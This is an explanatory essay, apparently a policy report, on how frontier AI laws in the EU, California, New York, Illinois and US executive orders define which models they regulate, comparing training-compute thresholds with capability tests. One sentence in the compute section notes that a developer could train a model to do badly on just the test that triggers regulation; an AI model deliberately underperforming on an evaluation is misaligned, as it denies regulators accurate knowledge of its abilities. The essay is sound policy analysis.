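# How frontier AI law can define which systems it regulates as capabilities change

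## Why it is hard to say which AI systems a law covers

Frontier AI law consists of statutes and rules that place duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and reporting serious incidents afterwards. These duties apply only to a regulated class of models, systems or companies, which the law has to define. The European Union, California and New York define this class largely by how much computation was used to train a model. Other proposals define it by what a model can do, what people use it for, or which company built it.

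Lawyers treat this as a question of scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a law regulates, whom, where and from when, and argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to define what is regulated. The existing definitions of AI that Schuett surveyed cover game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate, and many rely on the word "intelligence", which is no easier to define. The definitions are flexible, and some are still usable after decades, but definitions this vague contain little that could go out of date. A precise definition gives a company a clear answer, but new technology can make it outdated.

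### A test that developers can apply in advance

People can obey and enforce a law about a category of products only if they can tell which products are in it. The term "frontier model" is too vague for that. It means a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the list changes with every round of releases. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, when a statute leaves such a term undefined, some firms spend money on duties they do not owe, others break the law unintentionally and are penalized, and disputes lead to litigation. Courts may also object. The EU principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to find out exactly what their obligations are, and in the United States a statute so vague that ordinary people have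 to guess at its meaning violates due process.

Timing narrows the choice of test further, because some duties begin before a model exists. When the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) told companies to notify the Commission of models in the Act's strictest tier, including models they were only planning to train. At that stage, a company can estimate the size of the training run from its budget, chip order, design and dataset, but it can't measure what the model is able to do until the model is trained. So a test of capabilities, though closer to what legislators care about, may come too late for the duties that matter most to them.

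### The harm and the proxy

Legislators want to prevent harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. They cannot directly regulate "models that will cause a catastrophe", because no one can tell beforehand which models those are. Instead, they use a proxy, an observable property that tends to accompany the harm. A minimum driving age works the same way, with age standing in for judgement at the wheel.

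*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) oppose compute thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, but they accept that laws routinely use proxies and do not object to that in itself. Their concerns are how well compute tracks its target and how companies respond once they know the threshold. A firm with a reason to stay just under a threshold will often find a way to do so, which makes the figure less informative once it is written into law.

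When a proxy fits its target poorly, a legal definition can be over-inclusive, covering things that do not pose the risk the law aims at, or under-inclusive, missing things that do. The Commission's guidelines illustrate both errors. They treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets both conditions, while a smaller model might fall below the compute threshold and still handle a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission makes exceptions for both cases, excluding the transcription model and including the smaller one. These exceptions are sensible, but they require a developer near the threshold to judge how general its model is, which the threshold was meant to make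 unnecessary.

### Model, system, use and developer

A definition also needs an object to attach to, and there are four candidates.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with their architecture, the arrangement that makes them usable. It defines a system as one or more models plus an interface that takes inputs from the world and delivers outputs to it, and whatever else connects the parts. In practice, a system may also include standing instructions, content filters, a search tool, or permission to run code. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. A use is what somebody does with a system, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays. The developer is the company, and a law can select companies by criteria unrelated to any single model.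 Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest annual spending on AI research or on computing.

The boundary between model and system causes the most trouble, partly because lawmakers inherited unclear terms. Sun and colleagues traced most official definitions back to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose 2024 memorandum gives several inconsistent descriptions of an "AI model". The OECD deliberately left liability aside, but the EU AI Act has to address it because it gives model providers and system providers different duties.

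Courts have already had to decide where a model ends and the system built on it begins. In the Chinese case of AlienChat, a chatbot application that produced obscene material, the court convicted the application's developers but did not fault the underlying model, because other components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, told regulators that its matching algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in privacy law mostly explain these outcomes, but the case shows that a company can rely heavily on the distinction between model and system in its defence.

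Whatever a law regulates, it leaves something out. OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are "harnesses", software that lets a model operate a computer by itself, and Sexton points out that rules about models do not cover them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the main AI laws to an illustrative product, a chest X-ray reader that also retrieves patient records, drafts referrals and in one deployment books the follow-up appointment. All of the laws cover its data and its model, and most cover its output, but none covers the stage at which the software acts.

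Much of the argument over "regulating models" or "regulating companies" confuses what triggers a law with what its duties concern. The two can differ, as when a statute selects companies by their spending and then requires them to test particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a law triggered by a company's characteristics, with duties that often concern the company's procedures and activities as a whole. Any requirements about particular models would fit into that wider regime.

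### How to count the computation

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first, pre-training, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good outputs, to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent". Inference is running the finished model on a task. A model that generates more text while working on a problem uses more inference compute and often gets better answers.

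For the training stages there is a simple estimate, which the Commission's guidelines give for large language models of the standard design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. If a model sends each token through only part of the network, P should count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

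Pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25. That puts the model over the EU threshold but at only about a ninth of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. Post-training makes up some 18 percent of this total, which is realistic given that Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pre-training once took roughly 99 percent of the compute, and that by 2025 industry observers put the post-training share at 10 to 20 percent.

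A regulator can check such a figure by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. With the values the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.2 million chip-hours, or 26 days on 10,000 chips.

The compute count is less exact than the formula makes it look. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, which for 1.1 × 10^25 means anything from 0.77 to 1.43 × 10^25, so an honest estimate could put this model on either side of the threshold. The count also depends on what is included. Under the guidelines, a developer must include the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded, but need not include the compute used to train the parent model in a distillation. *Hardware-Level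 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation can give a developer comparable capability for substantially less compute. Two equally capable models can therefore have very different official compute counts.

### How the target moves

The relation between any proxy and the danger it stands for changes over time, so legislators cannot simply choose a proxy, accept some errors in borderline cases and correct the worst of them. The relation changes in three ways.

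Training a model to a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Researchers measure this by fixing a level of ability and recording how much compute successive models needed to reach it; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is one such attempt. The estimates that *The Closing Window* (2026) collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold fall each year. At the slow end, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. At the fast end, this happens in under seven months. A fixed compute threshold therefore starts to miss models that lawmakers meant to cover, and this has begun to happen. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure. Meanwhile,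 *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train models grows about fourfold a year. The same threshold can thus miss a dangerous model trained with relatively little compute while covering a growing number of large models that have become ordinary.

A system can also change after its release. Its developer updates it, and other people can train it further or build software around it. Fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pre-training. For the model in the example above, that is under 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below either threshold, however much it changes the model's abilities. Some changes involve no training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes Big Sleep, in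 which Google connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, producing the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. The paper also cites a technique that uses more compute at inference, which let a model with 4 billion parameters match much stronger reasoning models. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

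Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, do not conclude that rules about models are useless, because they think most systems built on a model add nothing that changes its safety. They worry about the minority that do, since a developer cannot test before release every setup that outsiders will later think of.

Finally, people put systems to new uses, which can change the risks even if the software stays the same. If a model that answers questions is used to control a robot, its mistakes can have physical effects. In a government laboratory that holds classified data on pathogens, the same model may be able to do things that no outside tester could have seen. A legal test based only on the model's compute or capabilities would miss these changes, while one based on use would catch them if someone noticed and reported the new use.

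### Medical devices as a comparison

Medical device regulators have dealt with much of this problem for longer than AI law has existed. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration have spent decades deciding which software counts as a device, based largely on what the manufacturer says the product is for. After approval, manufacturers fix bugs and retrain algorithms, hospitals try products on patients they were not designed for, and types of product that once seemed risky become familiar enough for lighter rules. Regulators have had to specify which of these events require a new review, and they have left a public record of rules, approvals and mistakes. The comparison is limited because a general-purpose model, unlike a medical device, has no stated purpose. It is most useful for deciding what to do when a product changes after the regulator has made a decision about it.

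## The case for defining the class by training compute

People who defend compute thresholds treat training compute as a proxy for risk, not a direct measure of it. Heim and Koessler link the two in three steps: more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (the error in its predictions), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each link has exceptions, so they call compute a "very crude" proxy. They still think it is the best available way to decide which models to examine, as long as the results then determine the developer's obligations.

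### A first filter

Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and without a filter a regulator would have to examine every model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that requiring these tests for every new model would put many startups out of business, and that most of the thousands of tests would be on models that foreseeably pose no such risk. A compute threshold limits testing to a few companies, which already spend enough to afford it.

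Heim and Koessler's version has two stages. When a model crosses the compute threshold, its developer notifies the regulator, tests the model and assesses its risks. The developer then compares the results with capability thresholds that determine which safeguards the law requires. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can start at the compute threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. In general, duties triggered by a cruder proxy should be less burdensome and more provisional.

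This two-stage approach limits the burden of over-inclusion, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. It does much less about under-inclusion. Better tests at the second stage would not help, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches them.

Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds to decide when a fuller risk assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. That number is easy to check and roughly identifies the platforms that matter, even though platforms don't become dangerous at exactly that size.

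Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules to apply regardless of training compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a system, and copyright problems arise with models of any size. They would use the compute threshold only to address large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

### Why compute suits this job

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists much the same advantages as Heim and Koessler. One is that developers can estimate compute before training, and they already do so carefully because a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, when a thief could already steal a partly trained model.

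Outsiders can also check a developer's training compute figure afterwards. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector can estimate compute from billing records without seeing the model's design or training data. Checking a claim about capability requires much deeper access to the model, and two competent evaluators may still disagree. When a developer trains on its own chips, however, the regulator has to rely more on what the company reports.

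A compute threshold spares small firms because training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic 2024 price, renting the chips for a final training run costs about $70 million for 10^26 operations and about $7 million for 10^25. Universities and most startups cannot afford that. This protection weakens over time. By an estimate they cite, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the cost of crossing a fixed threshold halves over the same period.

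The claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade needs qualification. If a developer keeps the same design and training method but cuts compute to stay under the threshold, it gets a less capable model, which is roughly what legislators wanted. A benchmark is easier to game, because a developer could train a model to do badly on only the test that triggers regulation. But the Institute for Law & AI's article concedes that companies may account for compute creatively or outsource part of the work. The compute needed for a given capability also falls steadily, which Heim and Koessler regard as natural progress rather than circumvention. That distinction matters when judging a company's conduct, but either way the regulator faces a capable model below the threshold.

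Training compute can also help a regulator decide where to look for abilities that nobody has predicted. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The Institute for Law & AI's article argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, because a calculation is either right or wrong. If new abilities can appear suddenly in the largest models, a regulator can at least start by examining those models, whereas a list of known dangerous abilities would not show where to look for the next one.

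This argument also bears on where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler distinguish between models larger than any yet built, models about as large as the current leaders, and smaller ones. In mid-2024 they placed the first group at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and the second at 10^25 to 10^26. A threshold above every existing model focuses on the least understood systems but may miss dangerous ones that already exist. A threshold at the level of the current leaders lets a government check what companies claim about models already on sale. A much lower threshold would cover many more models. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so when the Institute for Law & AI's article appeared.

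Specialised models are the clearest gap in a definition based on training compute. Researchers set MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. Programs like this need far less compute than a large language model. Heim and Koessler doubt that a separate, lower threshold for biology would work well. Specialised biological tools take roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many laboratories. The tools' abilities also depend more on the quality of their data.

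### The 2023 order and SB 1047

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the US government about planned training runs above that size, report how they protected the resulting models and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 figure and reports that the first model on the market to cross it was Grok 3, in February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order. California's legislature had also passed SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, questioning whether a law should go by cost and computation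 "or whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

Newsom's objection is a good one against a law in which size alone determines a developer's duties. It is weaker against a law that uses size as a first filter, because somebody still has to choose which systems to evaluate. The article in Transformer, published the month after the veto, makes this point and adds that the other proposed filters also have problems. For example, the number of users is known only after release, which is too late to prevent the harm. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold.

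### The EU's presumption and how to rebut it

Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the Act's strictest tier, models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is evidence of these capabilities, not the definition of the tier. Under Article 51(2) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the developer may try to prove otherwise.

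Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer estimates a model's total training compute before starting a large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the model's compute, because later training may take it over the threshold.

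A developer that wants to rebut the presumption sends its arguments with the notification. It can submit benchmark results showing that the model falls short of the most advanced models, or forecasts of those results if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises developers to supply details such as the model's architecture, the number of training examples and the tools it is likely to use. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is likely to be harder the further the model's compute exceeds 10^25, since the Commission considers the size of the excess.

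A developer cannot avoid being included in the class by pointing out that its filters block dangerous requests, because building and maintaining such safeguards is one of the duties of developers in the class.

Filing arguments does not suspend these duties. Before the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer sees a draft of the decision and has the right to respond. If the Commission rejects them, the model has belonged to the class since it met the condition for membership. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the developer receives the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

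Unlike a bare threshold, the rebuttal takes account of progress in the best models, because the Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level and the standard rises as those models improve. If two models each took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, one with the methods of 2023 and one with those of 2026, a compute threshold would treat them the same. The developer of the older model could probably show that it is far behind the leaders, but the developer of the newer one might not be able to. The procedure can therefore correct some of the over-inclusion that comes with an ageing threshold, but only one model at a time. This will become a burden if tens of models cross the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) expected in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

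The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission can address under-inclusion by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. All of this rests partly on guidelines that do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

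### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are simpler and more rigid. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Including the word "integer" prevents a dispute over whether integer operations count, which could arise under the EU Act because its threshold mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler recommended the broader wording in case developers change the kind of arithmetic they use for training.

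Under the California law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the law applies before the run reaches that threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and follow a safety framework, which includes the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about models that cross them.

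This is close to the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommend. The state selects models by compute, and their measured capabilities then determine which safeguards apply. But each company chooses its own capability thresholds, so it decides how strict the second stage is.

SB 53 does not let developers rebut their models' classification or let regulators designate models below the threshold, so a weak model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and a stronger one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law. When a state department recommends changes to the definition each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, how simple the test is,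 and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Defenders of compute thresholds claim these as their main practical advantages, and a definition based on capability tests would struggle with all three.

The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, originally defined the class differently from California, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal news site. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, or if a developer had distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments removed the cost floor and the distillation rule. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The definition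 in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's almost word for word.

The two deletions had opposite effects. Removing the $100 million cost floor widened the class. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so the original law would not have covered a model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures. As computing gets cheaper, a cost floor exempts models trained with more compute, whether or not those models have become safer.

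Removing the rule on distillation also narrowed the class, probably by more. At the same price per operation, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7 percent of the general threshold. The original law could cover a model trained with that little compute because of the model it was distilled from. Under the amended law, a distilled model falls within the class only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The new test is simpler because a regulator no longer has to establish which model's outputs another company trained on, but New York lost its only rule aimed at distillation, one of the best-known ways to get high capability from little compute.

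Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a frontier model. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, which somewhat weakens the idea that a crude proxy should trigger only light duties. But the audits apply only to developers that also exceed the $500 million revenue test. Auditors check compliance with the law's transparency and safety requirements, and an audit does not by itself determine whether a company may release a model. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives would adopt the same 10^26 definition nationally, as Maldonado notes.

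### What counts as training compute

The threshold figures are comparable only if everyone counts the same things. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They pointed out that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate for every fine-tuned version. The EU and all three states rejected this advice, and the growth of reinforcement learning has since made the argument that fine-tuning adds little compute much weaker.

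| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
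| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Way out for a model above the threshold | Rebuttal | None |
| Way in for a model below the threshold | Designation | None |

The state laws count compute from the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. They introduce this list with the word "include", so it may not be complete, and whether the laws also cover synthetic data is debatable.

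Which computation counts as training can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating private text for the model to learn from. Pre-training and reinforcement learning together total 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. Counting the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model under those laws. The model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 on any of these counts, but a model trained with a tenth of the compute would raise the same problem there. The Commission's rules would put that smaller model over the threshold because they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. If the developer made the data public, it could leave that compute out, and the model would fall below the threshold.

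Some of the EU's choices are hard to reconcile with the purpose of the count. Under the Commission's guidelines, the general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer who merges the weights of two existing models must add the compute that went into both, but an exception lets one who distils a model leave out the parent's compute. Yet in both cases the new model inherits capability from earlier computation, whether the developer's own or someone else's.

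Even a complete count of training compute would understate the effect of post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, even when they add very little to the official total. They suggest lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten, to leave room for later improvements. A lower threshold would also bring more harmless models into the class.

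## The case for defining the class by measured capability

Legislators care about training compute only because it tends to accompany dangerous abilities. Supporters of a capability-based definition want the law to test for those abilities directly. A model that can break into a bank's computers would then be regulated, however little compute its developer used to train it. Developers couldn't avoid the law through distillation or more efficient training, because the test would measure the finished model's abilities. Such a test could also cover the Claude models of 2026 that advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 FLOP.

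### A definition that moves with the models

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, expects a fixed compute threshold to end up covering models it shouldn't and missing models it should cover. Legislators meant the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a handful of models, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The resulting audits and reports are a "compliance tax" on developers of harmless models. The threshold can also miss small, strong models, which developers can make by distillation, by removing some of a large model's parameters or by storing them less precisely.

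Maldonado wants Congress to give the job of defining frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. Those risks are fairly narrow. The statutes address mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. CAISI would therefore need tests for a few dangerous abilities, and could leave discrimination and surveillance to laws about how people use AI.

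Sexton, at the think tank Third Way, is more accepting of compute, considering it a workable proxy for now, but expects the case for a capability-based definition to grow stronger as frontier AI advances. Sexton would base a federal law on the definition the states already share and let the government, in coordination with CAISI, designate additional models by capability. The EU has a similar arrangement.

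A capability definition can be relative, covering models that match the best of their day, or absolute, covering any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Suppose three models can plan a serious cyberattack in 2026 and thirty can do so in 2028. Under a relative definition, the original three leave the class when stronger models overtake them, even though they can still plan the attack. An absolute definition covers all thirty, so the class grows much as it would under a fixed compute threshold, except that every model in it has the dangerous ability.

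Maldonado seems to want a definition that tracks dangerous capabilities and also keeps the class small. These aims conflict once a dangerous ability becomes common. A relative definition makes more sense if legislators mainly fear abilities that nobody has seen yet, since those are most likely to appear in the strongest models. An absolute definition is better for a known danger, at least until defences improve enough for a regulator to raise the threshold.

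### Executive Order 14409

The United States already has a capability definition of this kind in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the order to that announcement. The order sets no compute threshold and works as follows:

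1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
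4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help to choose those partners. They would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

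The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The text only partly supports that report. It requires the agencies to run a benchmarking process but does not require a company to hand over an unreleased model. If a company refused, the NSA could presumably still test the model once it was on sale.

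The agencies can assess models under development, so this scheme avoids some of the delay that is usually a drawback of capability tests. However, a company still cannot know before training whether the finished model will be covered.

The definition is also narrow. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too tight, or the review is too short to find the risks.

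### From voluntary review to "de facto licensing"

The government intervened on specific models before the threshold was due. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

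In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's products will not treat the next request as optional. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that officials acted without public rules, disclosure or a clear way to challenge their decisions in court, which would let a president favour some companies and punish others.

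The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, and its label is slightly overstated. Export controls are a separate legal power, so using them against Anthropic does not make the order itself a licensing law. But the dates support Conner's broader point. Officials restricted one company's models and delayed another's before the framework's 1 August deadline, so they cannot have been applying the finished version.

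The administration then completed the framework without publishing it. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the White House had previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records. The government's first response was 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders could not establish, among other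 things, which models it covers.

In early October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, the force agreed deadlines with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

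None of these commitments defines a covered frontier model. The accord applies to companies because they signed it. A Chinese report of the meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that there is still no complete definition of the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor. The companies may therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should examine. *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had raised a similar problem with the secret framework, pointing out that a bank's outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

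### A threshold that developers cannot see

A developer that is not allowed to know the threshold cannot tell how much to budget for government review, when it can release a model, or whether a change to the training would take the model over the threshold. Secrecy also affects developers unequally. In September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs and could entrench the big labs' models.

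The order lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies. This may be enough for a large company in regular contact with the government, but a startup would learn its status only by approaching the agencies with a model already in development. The startup would also have little recourse if it thought the answer was wrong, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can respond to a draft of the decision.

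There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain unfixed software flaws, and publishing it could show foreign governments which kinds of attack the NSA knows about. Developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores less meaningful. In its letter, the coalition concedes that the government may need to withhold some portions.

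These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact passing score. They are much weaker for the list of abilities tested, a rough description of the level that matters, and the procedure for challenging a result. Examiners routinely publish a syllabus but keep the exam paper secret, and the administration could do much the same.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No qualified expert outside the agencies is in a position to catch mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while the agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers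 whose models they would assess. This could make the classifications more accurate without releasing secrets, but it would not help a small developer find out in advance where the threshold is.

### The EU's published criteria

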